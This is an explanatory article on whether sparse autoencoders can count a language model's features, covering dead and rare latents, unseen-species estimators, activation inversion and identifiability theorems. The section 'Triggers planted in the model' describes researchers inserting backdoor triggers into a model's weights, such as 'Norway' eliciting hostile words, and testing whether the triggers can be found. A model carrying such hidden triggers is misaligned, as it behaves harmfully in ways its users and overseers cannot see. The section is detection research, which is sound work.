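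The number of dead latents is a poor guide to how many features a model has, because it can change greatly with the mean activation, which has little to do with the number of features.

### Fifty latents out of 4,096

*Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (Wu and Zhu, 2026) studies two models that process images and text and exchange lists of numbers instead of words. Each message has 1,026 positions with 512 numbers each. Wu and Zhu trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on messages from nine sets of reasoning problems. Only 50 of the latents ever fired, even though training used an auxiliary loss and replaced dead latents early on.

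Wu and Zhu warn against concluding that the models communicate with a vocabulary of 50 concepts. They give three other possible explanations: the messages may occupy few linear dimensions, many positions may repeat the same content, or the SAE's training may have collapsed onto a few latents. The system's documentation suggests that repetition matters, because it places the meaningful content in only 18 of the 1,026 positions.

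The reconstructions had a relative error of about 1 per cent, and each is a weighted sum of the same 50 directions, so the messages must lie close to a space of at most 50 dimensions, out of a possible 512. This is some evidence that failed training alone does not explain the low number. But the error is an average over all positions, and the 18 meaningful positions are less than 2 per cent of the total, so they could need more directions without much effect on the average.

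Even a true dimensionality of 50 would not imply 50 features, since superposition can fit more features than dimensions. The SAE also allowed 16 active latents per position, almost a third of those in use, so its activations were not very sparse. Wu and Zhu recommend training with several seeds, testing on held-out data and comparing the SAE with simpler methods such as PCA. Messages about other kinds of problems might activate other latents.

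### A purple bird and a hurricane

Klotz and colleagues looked for human concepts in SAEs trained on images. One of their datasets contains bird photographs labeled for 312 attributes, such as bill shape. They passed the photographs through CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, and trained SAEs on the resulting representations. For each attribute, they looked for up to three latents that together best predicted the label.

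In an SAE with 256 latents, the search for latents that represent purple underparts failed. None of the four photographs that most strongly activated the chosen latents showed a bird with purple underparts. Klotz and colleagues explain that very few birds in the dataset have them, so the SAE had too few examples to learn a dedicated latent.

Rarity is a plausible explanation, but the example does not rule out others. The SAE had only 256 latents, so it could not have given each of the 312 labelled attributes its own, even if it had represented nothing else in the photographs. It also did not reliably distinguish where a colour appeared on the bird. Three of the top four photographs for orange *upperparts* showed birds that were orange underneath.

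Another possibility is that CLIP barely represents purple underparts. A linear probe on CLIP's full output can test this. If the probe detects the attribute and no combination of latents does, the information is in the model but the dictionary doesn't capture it. Klotz and colleagues trained such probes, which on average detected the attributes much better than the latents did. CLIP therefore represented at least some of the concepts missing from the dictionary.

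An SAE can learn a latent for a rare concept if there are enough examples in total. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained SAEs on GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind. In their labelled data, points on the globe without a tropical cyclone outnumbered points with one by about 10,000 to 1. An SAE with 4,096 latents still learned a latent that followed individual storms and was active in all the major ocean basins where cyclones form.

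The training data came from 40 years of weather and contained 2.39 billion activations for the layer. If one in 10,000 involved a cyclone, that would be about 239,000 activations. A hurricane probably also changes GraphCast's activations a great deal, which increases the error from omitting its feature, p × a², where p is how often the feature fires and a is how strongly. By contrast, purple feathers on the belly are a small part of a photograph, and a bird dataset contains only a handful of examples.

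### How much text it takes to see a rare feature

If a dictionary has a latent for a feature, the chance of missing it in a sample is easy to calculate. Suppose that the latent fires on a fraction r of tokens, independently from one token to the next. The probability that it never fires in N tokens is

(1 − r)^N ≈ e^(−rN)

A latent that fires once per 100 million tokens has r = 0.00000001. One of De Schamphelaere and colleagues' scans covered 16 million tokens. In a sample of that size, the expected number of activations, rN, is 0.16, and the chance that the latent never fires is e^(−0.16), or 85 per cent. In 400 million tokens, the amount used for the SAEs on Qwen's chatbot, rN is 4 and the chance falls to about 2 per cent.

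| The latent fires once per | Chance of never firing in 16 million tokens | Chance of never firing in 400 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 10 million tokens | 20% | almost 0 |
| 100 million tokens | 85% | 2% |
| 1 billion tokens | 98% | 67% |

The formula also gives a 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the firing rate of a latent that has not fired. The limit is the rate at which the chance of no activation would be 5 per cent. Setting e^(−rN) to 0.05 gives rN ≈ 3, so the limit is about 3/N. After 16 million tokens without an activation, it is about once per 5.3 million tokens. A latent just below this limit would fire almost 200 times in a billion tokens, so it would be premature to call it dead after such a scan.

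Tokens in text are not independent, because words and topics come in bursts. An article about beekeeping mentions hives repeatedly, and the next thousand articles may not mention them. Web collections also contain copies of the same page. De Schamphelaere and colleagues labelled 180 of 1,998 latents "single-source", meaning that their activating passages share an origin.

A feature that fires in bursts is easier to miss. If the latent that fires once per 100 million tokens on average fires 50 times in each document that activates it, such a document turns up only once per 5 billion tokens. The chance of seeing no such document in 400 million tokens is e^(−0.08), or 92 per cent instead of 2 per cent. The upper limit on the firing rate after 16 million tokens without an activation also becomes 50 times higher, about one activation per 107,000 tokens.

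Counting documents instead of tokens reduces the problem. If the 16 million tokens come from 16,000 unrelated documents and the latent fires in none of them, the 95 per cent limit is 3/16,000, or about 1.9 in 10,000 documents. Copied or closely related documents would still make the sample effectively smaller. The limit also applies only to the kind of text sampled, so a latent that never fires on web pages could still fire often in conversations.

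### Estimating how many features remain unseen

The same arithmetic can be extended from one feature to a whole population of features. Ecologists have long had this problem, because a butterfly survey misses some species. The Good–Turing and Chao1 estimators use the species caught only once or twice to estimate what the survey missed. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) states this idea in its title.

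Suppose that an ecologist catches 20 butterflies from eight species. Four species turn up once, two turn up twice, one turns up five times and one seven times. The Good–Turing estimator gives the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species:

species seen once / butterflies caught = 4/20 = 20%

This works because, if the ecologist removed one of the 20 butterflies at random, there would be a 4 in 20 chance that its species did not occur among the other 19. That butterfly would have been a new species if the ecologist had caught it last. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), it came from his work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where they needed to estimate the frequencies of rare items in language to break codes.

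Good–Turing estimates how much of the population's total frequency is unseen, not how many species are. For the number of species, ecologists often use Chao1, which Anne Chao introduced in 1984:

unseen species ≥ (species seen once)² / (2 × species seen twice) = 4²/(2 × 2) = 4

The ecologist should therefore expect at least 12 species in total. The formula follows from the probabilities of small counts. If a species turns up λ times per survey on average, the probabilities of seeing it zero, one and two times are e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. When all species are equally common, the formula gives exactly the expected number of unseen species. When some are rarer than others, the true number of unseen species is higher, so Chao1 gives a lower limit.

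Unlike a butterfly, which belongs to only one species, a token can carry several features at once. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) extends the Good–Turing estimator to this case. The formula is the same, but it now gives the expected number of new features in the next observation. If 1,000 features have each appeared on exactly one of 16 million tokens, the expected rate is about one new feature per 16,000 tokens.

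Consider again the illustrative model with a million features, in which the feature at rank r is present on 0.1/r of the tokens. If a researcher could observe all of its features directly, and tokens were independent, the expected results would be:

| Tokens sampled | Features seen once | Features seen twice | Unseen, by Chao1 | Unseen, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 182,000 | 45,000 | 367,000 | 723,000 |
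| 16 million | 138,000 | 162,000 | 59,000 | 64,000 |

With 16 million tokens, the Chao1 estimate is close to the true number of features. With one million, it accounts for only half of the features missing from the sample, though it still indicates that many are missing.

The estimators work much less well on an SAE. No published work appears to apply either of them to a sparse dictionary, and the dictionary's fixed width is a good reason for caution. Suppose a researcher has only a dictionary of this model's 32,768 most frequent features. The rarest of them fires about 49 times in 16 million tokens, so no latent fires only once or twice. Good–Turing then gives a zero chance of finding a new feature, and the version of Chao1 that can handle samples with no species seen twice gives zero unseen features, even though the model has 967,000 more.

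Training the dictionary leaves out the rare features, which are the ones the estimators depend on. A count of latents can include only the limited set of features that the dictionary learned.

The estimators could still help to separate rare latents from dead ones. Suppose that 30,000 of 32,768 latents fire in a sample, 400 once and 500 twice. Chao1 then estimates that at least 400²/(2 × 500) = 160 of the 2,768 silent latents would fire on more text of the same kind. The rest could be dead or extremely rare. It would again be better to count documents than tokens, because a latent that fires twice in one article would otherwise look like one seen on two separate occasions. Weak accidental activations would also have to stay below the counting threshold, since each one could make a dead latent look rare.

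### Writing text that activates a direction

A researcher can look for text that activates a rare feature instead of waiting for the feature to appear. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to generate such text. They inserted a direction into the copy's activations in place of a placeholder word, and first trained the copy on pairs of directions and texts. They then used reinforcement learning. The copy generated a text, and they ran the text through the unmodified model. The reward was the highest cosine similarity between the inserted direction and the unmodified model's activations near the end of the text.

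One advantage of this method, called activation inversion, is that anyone can check a success by running the text through the original model. If the latent fires, it was not dead.

One test of the text generator used 512 latents from an SAE with about 131,000. The generator had been trained on directions from a larger SAE on the same layer, but not on this SAE. It wrote 64 texts of up to 64 tokens for each latent. At least one text in a batch of eight fired the latent 89 per cent of the time. For 6.5 per cent of the latents, none of the 64 texts fired the latent.

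Success depended strongly on how often the latent fired on web text. The next table also includes a second test, on latents from the larger SAE, which had 2 million latents:

| Latents by frequency | 131,000 latents, 8 texts | 131,000 latents, 64 texts | 2 million latents, 8 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest quarter | 62% | 76% | 18% |
| Second quarter | 97% | 99% | 33% |
| Third quarter | 98% | 99% | 52% |
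| Most frequent quarter | 98% | 100% | 79% |

In the smaller SAE, nearly all the failures are in the rarest quarter. The generator did worse on the larger SAE at every level, even though it had trained on other directions from that dictionary. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that the larger SAE's latents are narrower and so harder to hit, but did not test this.

Some text may still activate the latents on which the generator failed. In a separate random sample of 1,998 latents, the generator failed on 231, but these had fired a median of 2,760 times in a scan of 60.8 million tokens, or about once per 22,000 tokens. When another language model was given 16 of the passages that activated a latent, it wrote text that activated 84.5 per cent of the rarest latents. The generator, which was given only the latent's direction, activated 62.4 per cent.

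The generator's failure rate also varied with the kind of feature. It failed on 1.6 per cent of latents for topics and 4.5 per cent of those for words, but on 25 per cent of those for lists and tables and 38 per cent of those for fixed templates. Latents for lists, tables and templates depend on where a token stands in a structure. Extra training on the failures did not help. After one attempt, the generator succeeded on 26 latents it had previously failed on, but failed on 304 that had worked before.

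A failed attempt to make a latent fire is therefore weak evidence that it is dead. If half the silent latents in a dictionary could fire on some text, and the generator succeeded on 42 per cent of those, a failed attempt would raise the probability that a latent is dead only from 50 to 63 per cent. The 42 per cent is the generator's success rate on the rarest tenth of the random sample. The real increase may be smaller, because the test included no latents that were silent on ordinary text. De Schamphelaere and colleagues drew 2,000 latents for the random sample and dropped the two that never fired in the 60.8 million tokens.

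### Triggers planted in the model

Testing a method on silent features requires features that are known to exist but that ordinary text almost never activates. De Schamphelaere and colleagues came close to this by planting triggers in a model. They made 48 small additions to its weights, each of which made the model produce specific words after a specific trigger. For 32 of them, the trigger was a common word. After "Norway", for example, the model continued with "rage, hate, destroy". For the other 16, the trigger was a three-digit code at the end of a sentence about authentication.

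Each addition consists of two vectors, one that detects the trigger and one that writes the response. The generator received the detecting vector and wrote 16 texts, which counted as correct if they contained the trigger. For comparison, De Schamphelaere and colleagues searched 10 million passages of web text for the 16 whose activations were closest to the vector.

| Trigger | Generated texts that name it | Web passages that name it |
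|---|---|---|
| Common word | 69% | 49% |
| Three-digit code | 0% | 5% |

The 69 per cent figure is generous because the researchers tried both signs of the detecting vector and kept the one that named the trigger more often. A detecting vector works equally well with its sign reversed if the writing vector is reversed too. Someone who didn't already know the trigger would have to use both signs, and the share would fall to 35 per cent.

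Common words such as "Norway" also don't test what happens when a feature stays silent, because they appear all over the web. The search improved steadily as the number of passages grew, from 38 per cent with 1.25 million to 49 per cent with 10 million. The codes are harder, because a web page will hardly ever contain the right code in the right kind of sentence. The modified model responded to its own code in 95 per cent of test sentences, to the codes of other additions in 0.1 per cent, and never to random codes.

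For the codes, the generator had an exact direction for a feature that was certain to exist, but it never produced the right three digits. About a quarter of its texts contained some number, so it had detected that the trigger was numerical. Searching eight times as many web passages raised the hit rate only from 4 to 5 per cent, and the hits include any passage that happens to contain the three digits.

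The responses were easier to find than the triggers. When the generator received the writing vector, 85 per cent of its texts named the response to a common word, and 21 per cent named the response to a code. With the web search, the figure was 2 per cent in each case.

This part of the experiment also shows that a direction can have a meaning for a model even if no ordinary text comes close to activating it. Over the whole web search, the closest activation to a writing vector for a common word had an average cosine of 0.088, barely above the 0.065 for random directions. By this measure, almost nothing on the web activates these directions in the unmodified model. But the generator could usually name the words they stood for, which it never did for random directions.

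De Schamphelaere and colleagues could test the codes only because they had planted them and knew where to look. An SAE trained on web text would barely reduce its loss by having a latent for one of these codes, because p is close to zero in p × a². A search that starts from the SAE's latents would probably never find the code's direction.

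## Whether a count can be separated from its sample

An ordinary sample of text would not have revealed the planted codes, and neuroscientists similarly miss activity patterns that their tasks never evoke. The theorist Surya Ganguli told the Simons Foundation that dimensionality reflects both the complexity of the task and how the brain encodes it. A feature count also depends on both the text and the model.

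### Where the two fields differ

| | Brain area | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Units observed | A small sample in most experiments | All of them |
| Repeating an input | Gives a noisy, slightly different response | Gives the same activations |
| New inputs | Cost the animal's time and often months of training | Any text, at little cost |
| Most that the measurement can reach | The number of recorded neurons | The number of units for linear dimensions, the dictionary width for latents |
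| How activity changes | Gradually with time or angle | Features switch on and off from token to token |

The number of units limits linear dimensionality in both fields, but it matters more for language models on web text. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) compared models of different sizes on the Pile. Linear dimensionality rose by about 0.81 for every unit added, while intrinsic dimensionality hardly changed. In Gao and colleagues' terms, the linear measurements are closer to neuron-limited than to task-limited. They still depend on the text, since on sentences from an artificial grammar, linear dimensionality was higher for datasets that gzip compressed less.

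Features can outnumber the units, so the dictionary width, which the researcher chooses, usually limits a feature count. If a dictionary of 32,768 latents has 32,000 in use, most of that number comes from the chosen width. A neuroscientist also chooses how many neurons to record, but those neurons exist before the experiment, whereas training creates the latents. Seven dimensions measured across 100 neurons is therefore a finding, rather than mostly a result of how many neurons were recorded.

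Interpretability researchers have an advantage because they can run a model on any text. They can add computer code or Finnish poetry to the sample in an afternoon, which would have distinguished the two circuits in the earlier example. But they still have to know which text to try.

### Could text have a neural task complexity?

No published work appears to define a neural task complexity (NTC) for text. Gao and colleagues' proof implies that defining one would first require knowing how similar a model's activations are at two tokens a given distance apart.

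Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured this in five language models. They scaled the activations to have a mean of zero and an average squared length of 1, then averaged the dot product of activations τ tokens apart. If c(τ) is this average, the first step of Gao and colleagues' proof gives a rough ceiling for a long passage of T tokens:

D ≤ T / (1 + 2c(1)² + 2c(2)² + 2c(3)² + …)

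If similarity fell exponentially with a correlation length of 10 tokens, the ceiling would be about T/10. But according to *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026), correlations in natural language fall roughly as a power of the distance, which means that they have no single length. The difference is large, as these two illustrative curves show:

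| Similarity at distance τ | Ceiling for 1,000 tokens | Ceiling for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| exp(−τ/10) | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1/τ^0.25 | 12 | 119 |

Cagnetta and Acevedo trace the long correlations to the hierarchy of language, in which a word spans a token or two and a topic spans pages. They tested this on artificial sentences of 32 tokens, generated from a tree of hidden variables, each of which governed a block of 2, 4, 8 or more tokens. In a network trained on these sentences, similarity fell in steps, at the distances where two tokens stopped sharing a block. In the real models, similarity fell more slowly in deeper layers, so each layer would need its own ceiling.

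The correlations also change along a text. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that the similarity between two activations depends on their position in the text as well as the distance between them, and that intrinsic dimensionality grows as the text goes on. Gao and colleagues' averaging step does not require constant correlations, so the ceiling would still hold, but a ceiling estimated from opening paragraphs would not apply to whole books.

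A more serious problem is that a text sample contains many unrelated documents. *Unsupervised detection of semantic correlations in big data* (2024) describes an experiment that joined 150 tokens from each of two unrelated passages. As the text grew longer, a measure of intrinsic dimensionality per unit fell as a power law, but it stopped falling exactly at the join. Each document therefore acts like a separate stimulus, and their ceilings add up. With 12 dimensions per document, 10,000 documents would have a ceiling of 120,000, far above the 4,096 units of a typical model, so an NTC for text would be informative only for a single passage or a very small sample.

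Sparse features need a different formula because they switch on and off. Suppose k latents are active on each token, and each stays active for r tokens in a row on average. A text of T tokens then contains about kT/r runs of activity, so at most about that many different latents can appear. With k = 100 and r = 5, at most about 20,000 different latents can appear in 1,000 tokens.

Such runs reflect the structure of the text. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that latents stay active for longer in deeper layers, and that shuffling the tokens removes most of this increase. Removing one persistent latent from the activations during its run lowered the activations' similarity by 3 to 13 per cent, while removing a short-lived one lowered it by less than 1 per cent. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), latents from earlier tokens helped reconstruct later tokens, but only when the earlier tokens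 came from the same text in its original order. Still, the ceiling for 400 million tokens would be 8 billion latents, so in practice the dictionary width would set the limit.

### What capacity theory can and cannot say

Garg and colleagues derive their capacity bounds without any sample of text. If at most k of m features are active at once, k² log m neurons are enough. This is close to the minimum, which is on the order of (k²/log k) × log(m/k).

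To prove that this many neurons are enough, they give the features random directions. Let ε be the largest error allowed in a linear readout. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features can disturb a readout by at most k × ε/k = ε. With d neurons, their argument guarantees that such directions exist as long as

m < e^(dε²/4k²)

For 4,096 neurons and an error of up to half a feature's maximum strength, this gives:

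| Features active at once | Features guaranteed to fit |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 2 trillion |
| 5 | about 28,000 |
| 10 | about 13 |

The last figure is lower than the 4,096 features that would fit at right angles with no overlap, so the guarantee is useless in that case. It covers the worst case, in which all the overlaps shift a readout in the same direction. In practice they would partly cancel, and a real model could probably store far more.

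Capacity also depends on the text, through k, and on the type of readout. If the readout can be nonlinear, the number of neurons required grows roughly in proportion to k instead of k².

Even if we knew a model's exact capacity, we would not know how many features it had learned. The theorem proves that a suitable arrangement of directions exists, but training may never produce it. A model with room for 2 trillion features could have learned only 10,000.

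### The uniqueness theorem

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* is instead about which features a representation has. Suppose that a dictionary of M features describes every activation exactly, with at most K features active at a time, and that no combination of up to 2K of its directions nearly cancels out. Suppose also that a rival dictionary is exact and meets a similar condition. If the inputs are rich enough, the paper's theorem rules out any rival with fewer than K features active at a time, and any rival with fewer than M features in total and fewer than 2K active at a time. A rival with the same M and K must be the original dictionary in a different order. Under these conditions, M would be a property of the model.

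The richness condition requires that, for every set of K features, the combinations of strengths that the inputs produce do not all fit into a finite number of flat subspaces with fewer than K dimensions. When K is 2, the two strengths must occur in infinitely many different ratios.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. One dictionary has six latents, one for each colour and shape, and uses two of them for a blue square. Another has nine latents, one for each coloured shape, and uses only one. If a colour and a shape always occur together at equal strength, both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly, and the activations give no reason to prefer six features to nine. If the strength of blue varies independently of the strength of square, no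 single direction covers all blue squares, so the nine-latent dictionary can no longer reconstruct the activations exactly.

Real text cannot meet the condition as stated. A model reads a limited number of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so the number of possible texts is finite, and so is the number of ratios they can produce. This is a technicality, since a version of the theorem for approximate descriptions might need only a large and varied set of examples. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a related result for finite data, which requires at least as many data points as features. But the result identifies the smallest set of features that accounts for the data, and that set still depends on the sample.

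The number of combinations is a bigger obstacle. There are about 6 trillion ways to choose three features out of 32,768, and about 3 × 10³¹ ways to choose eight. A researcher can write strange texts to cover some of the missing combinations, but there are too many to cover them all. Other combinations are impossible, such as a text about jazz that is not about music.

Other theorems relax the condition but have limits of their own. The recovery principle only requires that, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other. But it guarantees recovery only for features that are common in the training text, so the result again depends on the sample. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery when features are so rare that almost every input contains at most one, but a French text about dogs already contains two. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026)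 says it is poorly understood whether trained SAEs learn dictionaries that meet such conditions.

### Testing whether the count levels off

A researcher can also enlarge the sample and see whether the count stops growing. Since several things limit the count, it helps to vary them one at a time:

| What increases | What stays fixed | What a plateau suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
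| Tokens from the same source | Kinds of text, width | The sample is large enough for this source | The dictionary is full |
| Kinds of text | Tokens, width | The added kinds contribute few new features | The dictionary is full, or the measure has stopped responding |
| Width | Text, tokens | The sample supports no more latents | Rare features have too few examples, or training fails |

The number of latents in use is a poor count for this test because it tends to rise with the width, so the number that reappear with a different random seed is better. For the Gemini embedding model, the shares reported in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* correspond to about 470 such latents at a width of 512, 3,560 at 4,096 and 17,900 at 32,768. The count grew 7.6-fold with the first eightfold increase in width and 5-fold with the second, so its growth is slowing but has not yet reached a plateau.

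The count of common features should level off before the count of rare ones, so plotting them separately would be useful. *Position* (2025), a paper on feature consistency, found in simulations that whether features of a given frequency were reproducible depended on the number of latents in the dictionary relative to the number of features at least that common.

Whether results plateau as the number of tokens grows depends on the measure. Besides the early plateau in reconstruction, Ghosh and colleagues found that scores barely changed between 5 million and 500 million tokens on a test of whether removing the latents for one category leaves other categories intact. Scores on another test, which tries to remove a whole area of knowledge from the model, varied widely with no steady trend. Matching latents were still increasing at 50 million tokens.

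*Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) is the best controlled test of how variety affects dimensionality. They measured the intrinsic dimensionality of activations in eight language models on 10,000 passages that each ended in a noun. They varied the number of different nouns from 1 to 10,000 while keeping the number of passages fixed. Their estimator compares the distances from each activation to its k nearest neighbours.

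When there were few nouns, a noun's nearest neighbours were mostly the same noun in other passages. The estimate then measured how one word's representation varies with context, and adding nouns lowered it. With more nouns, the neighbours included other words, and adding nouns raised the estimate. This change began at 10,000/k nouns, or about 78 for k = 128. The threshold depended on the dataset and the estimator's settings, and was the same for every model.

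The estimate levelled off with many nouns, and for k = 512 it was nearly the same for 2,500 and 5,000. At least 99.4 per cent of the neighbours were other words with 2,500 nouns, and at least 99.8 per cent with 5,000, so the estimator was making almost the same comparison in both cases. Because the measure can produce a plateau, the levelling off does not show that the model had no further directions for nouns.

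Failing to control for the variety of words sampled can reverse a result. In natural text, nouns had a higher intrinsic dimensionality than prepositions in nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B. But when Osman and colleagues used 25 nouns and 25 prepositions, with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher intrinsic dimensionality.

The amount of context must also stay fixed. In *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025), a different measure of dimensionality rose from about 3 to 8 as the context grew to 32 tokens, then fell to about 6.5 for longer contexts.

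Varying one factor at a time can produce false plateaus. A wider dictionary may find nothing new only because the sample has too few tokens, in which case more text would end the plateau. Even if the count levelled off when all three factors were varied together, it would cover only the kinds of text sampled. Adding another hundred ordinary websites, for example, would not reveal a feature that responds only to one secret code.

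### Is there a true number to find?

Some researchers think a saturation test could eventually reach a true number of features. In the atomic theory of Peng and colleagues, the model has a fixed list of features, and larger dictionaries recover more of it. By contrast, Paulo and Belrose see a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activation space, which could also be divided in other ways.

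The best argument for atoms is that some of the same latents appear in dictionaries that differ in width, training text or model. The widest dictionaries for the Gemini and Nemotron embedding models had about 11,000 pairs of latents whose activity correlated at 0.7 or above, including latents for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. About 27,000 pairs correlated at 0.5 or above.

Peng and colleagues explain the agreement with an analogy. Someone with a tiny vocabulary who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might invent the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word for the absence of a sidewalk. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient, so people with different experiences should settle on many of the same words.

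The agreement may come from the text, because both embedding models learned from human writing and their dictionaries were trained on the same texts. Even so, more than 90 per cent of the latents in each dictionary had no counterpart in the other at the stricter threshold. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorem does not prove that atoms exist. They note that the conclusion is so strong that a sceptic could take it as evidence against the theorem's assumption that models represent features linearly.

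The best argument against a single list of features comes from Leask and colleagues, who call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They compared dictionaries of different widths by adding latents from a larger one to a smaller one. Some of the added latents improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller dictionary was incomplete, while others made it worse because they repeated what it already represented.

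They then trained a second SAE on the directions of the first one's latents, to see whether those directions were sums of simpler parts. The latent for Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. Larger dictionaries therefore added composite latents as well as new information.

The atomic theory can explain both findings. It predicts that small dictionaries are incomplete, and it treats composite latents as "molecules" that form when a dictionary is too narrow or allows too few active latents. Peng and colleagues found that latents for related word prefixes overlapped less in a wider dictionary, with their median cosine falling from 0.144 at a width of 32,768 to 0.008 at 131,072. But the wider dictionary also allowed twice as many active latents, so the comparison does not show which change mattered.

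Researchers also choose the width of the second SAE, so the parts it finds may be no more basic than the latents they make up. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

Disagreement between random seeds is limited evidence against a true list of features, because training runs could settle on different solutions even if one exists. Korznikov and colleagues' simulations had such a list, and most types of SAE still recovered almost none of it.

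A third possibility is that a list of separate directions is the wrong thing to count. Lubana and colleagues show that the standard training objective assumes that each token's latents are independent of earlier ones and that about the same number are needed throughout a text. They also prove that if activations vary locally in at least as many directions as the SAE has active latents, an accurate SAE must switch latents even between neighbouring activations. The count then reflects how the SAE divided a continuous shape. They compare this to neuroscience, where similar findings led researchers to shift from studying independently firing features to studying the geometry of whole populations. Peng and colleagues reply that correlated atoms can produce such shapes, as the latents for months did with the dates of the year.

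A growing count fits both views, because if the list of atoms is long, new ones would keep appearing for many more doublings of the width. But if there are atoms, common latents that have already been found should survive in every wider dictionary that allows enough active latents, whereas if categories can always be divided further, those latents should keep splitting. About 70 per cent of latents at a width of 4,096 survived in the embedding models, which favours atoms. In the small language model Pythia, agreement between seeds fell as dictionaries grew, which Paulo and Belrose take as a sign that SAEs diverge with scale. Both results could hold for the same model, because the first comes from comparing different widths and the second from comparing different seeds.
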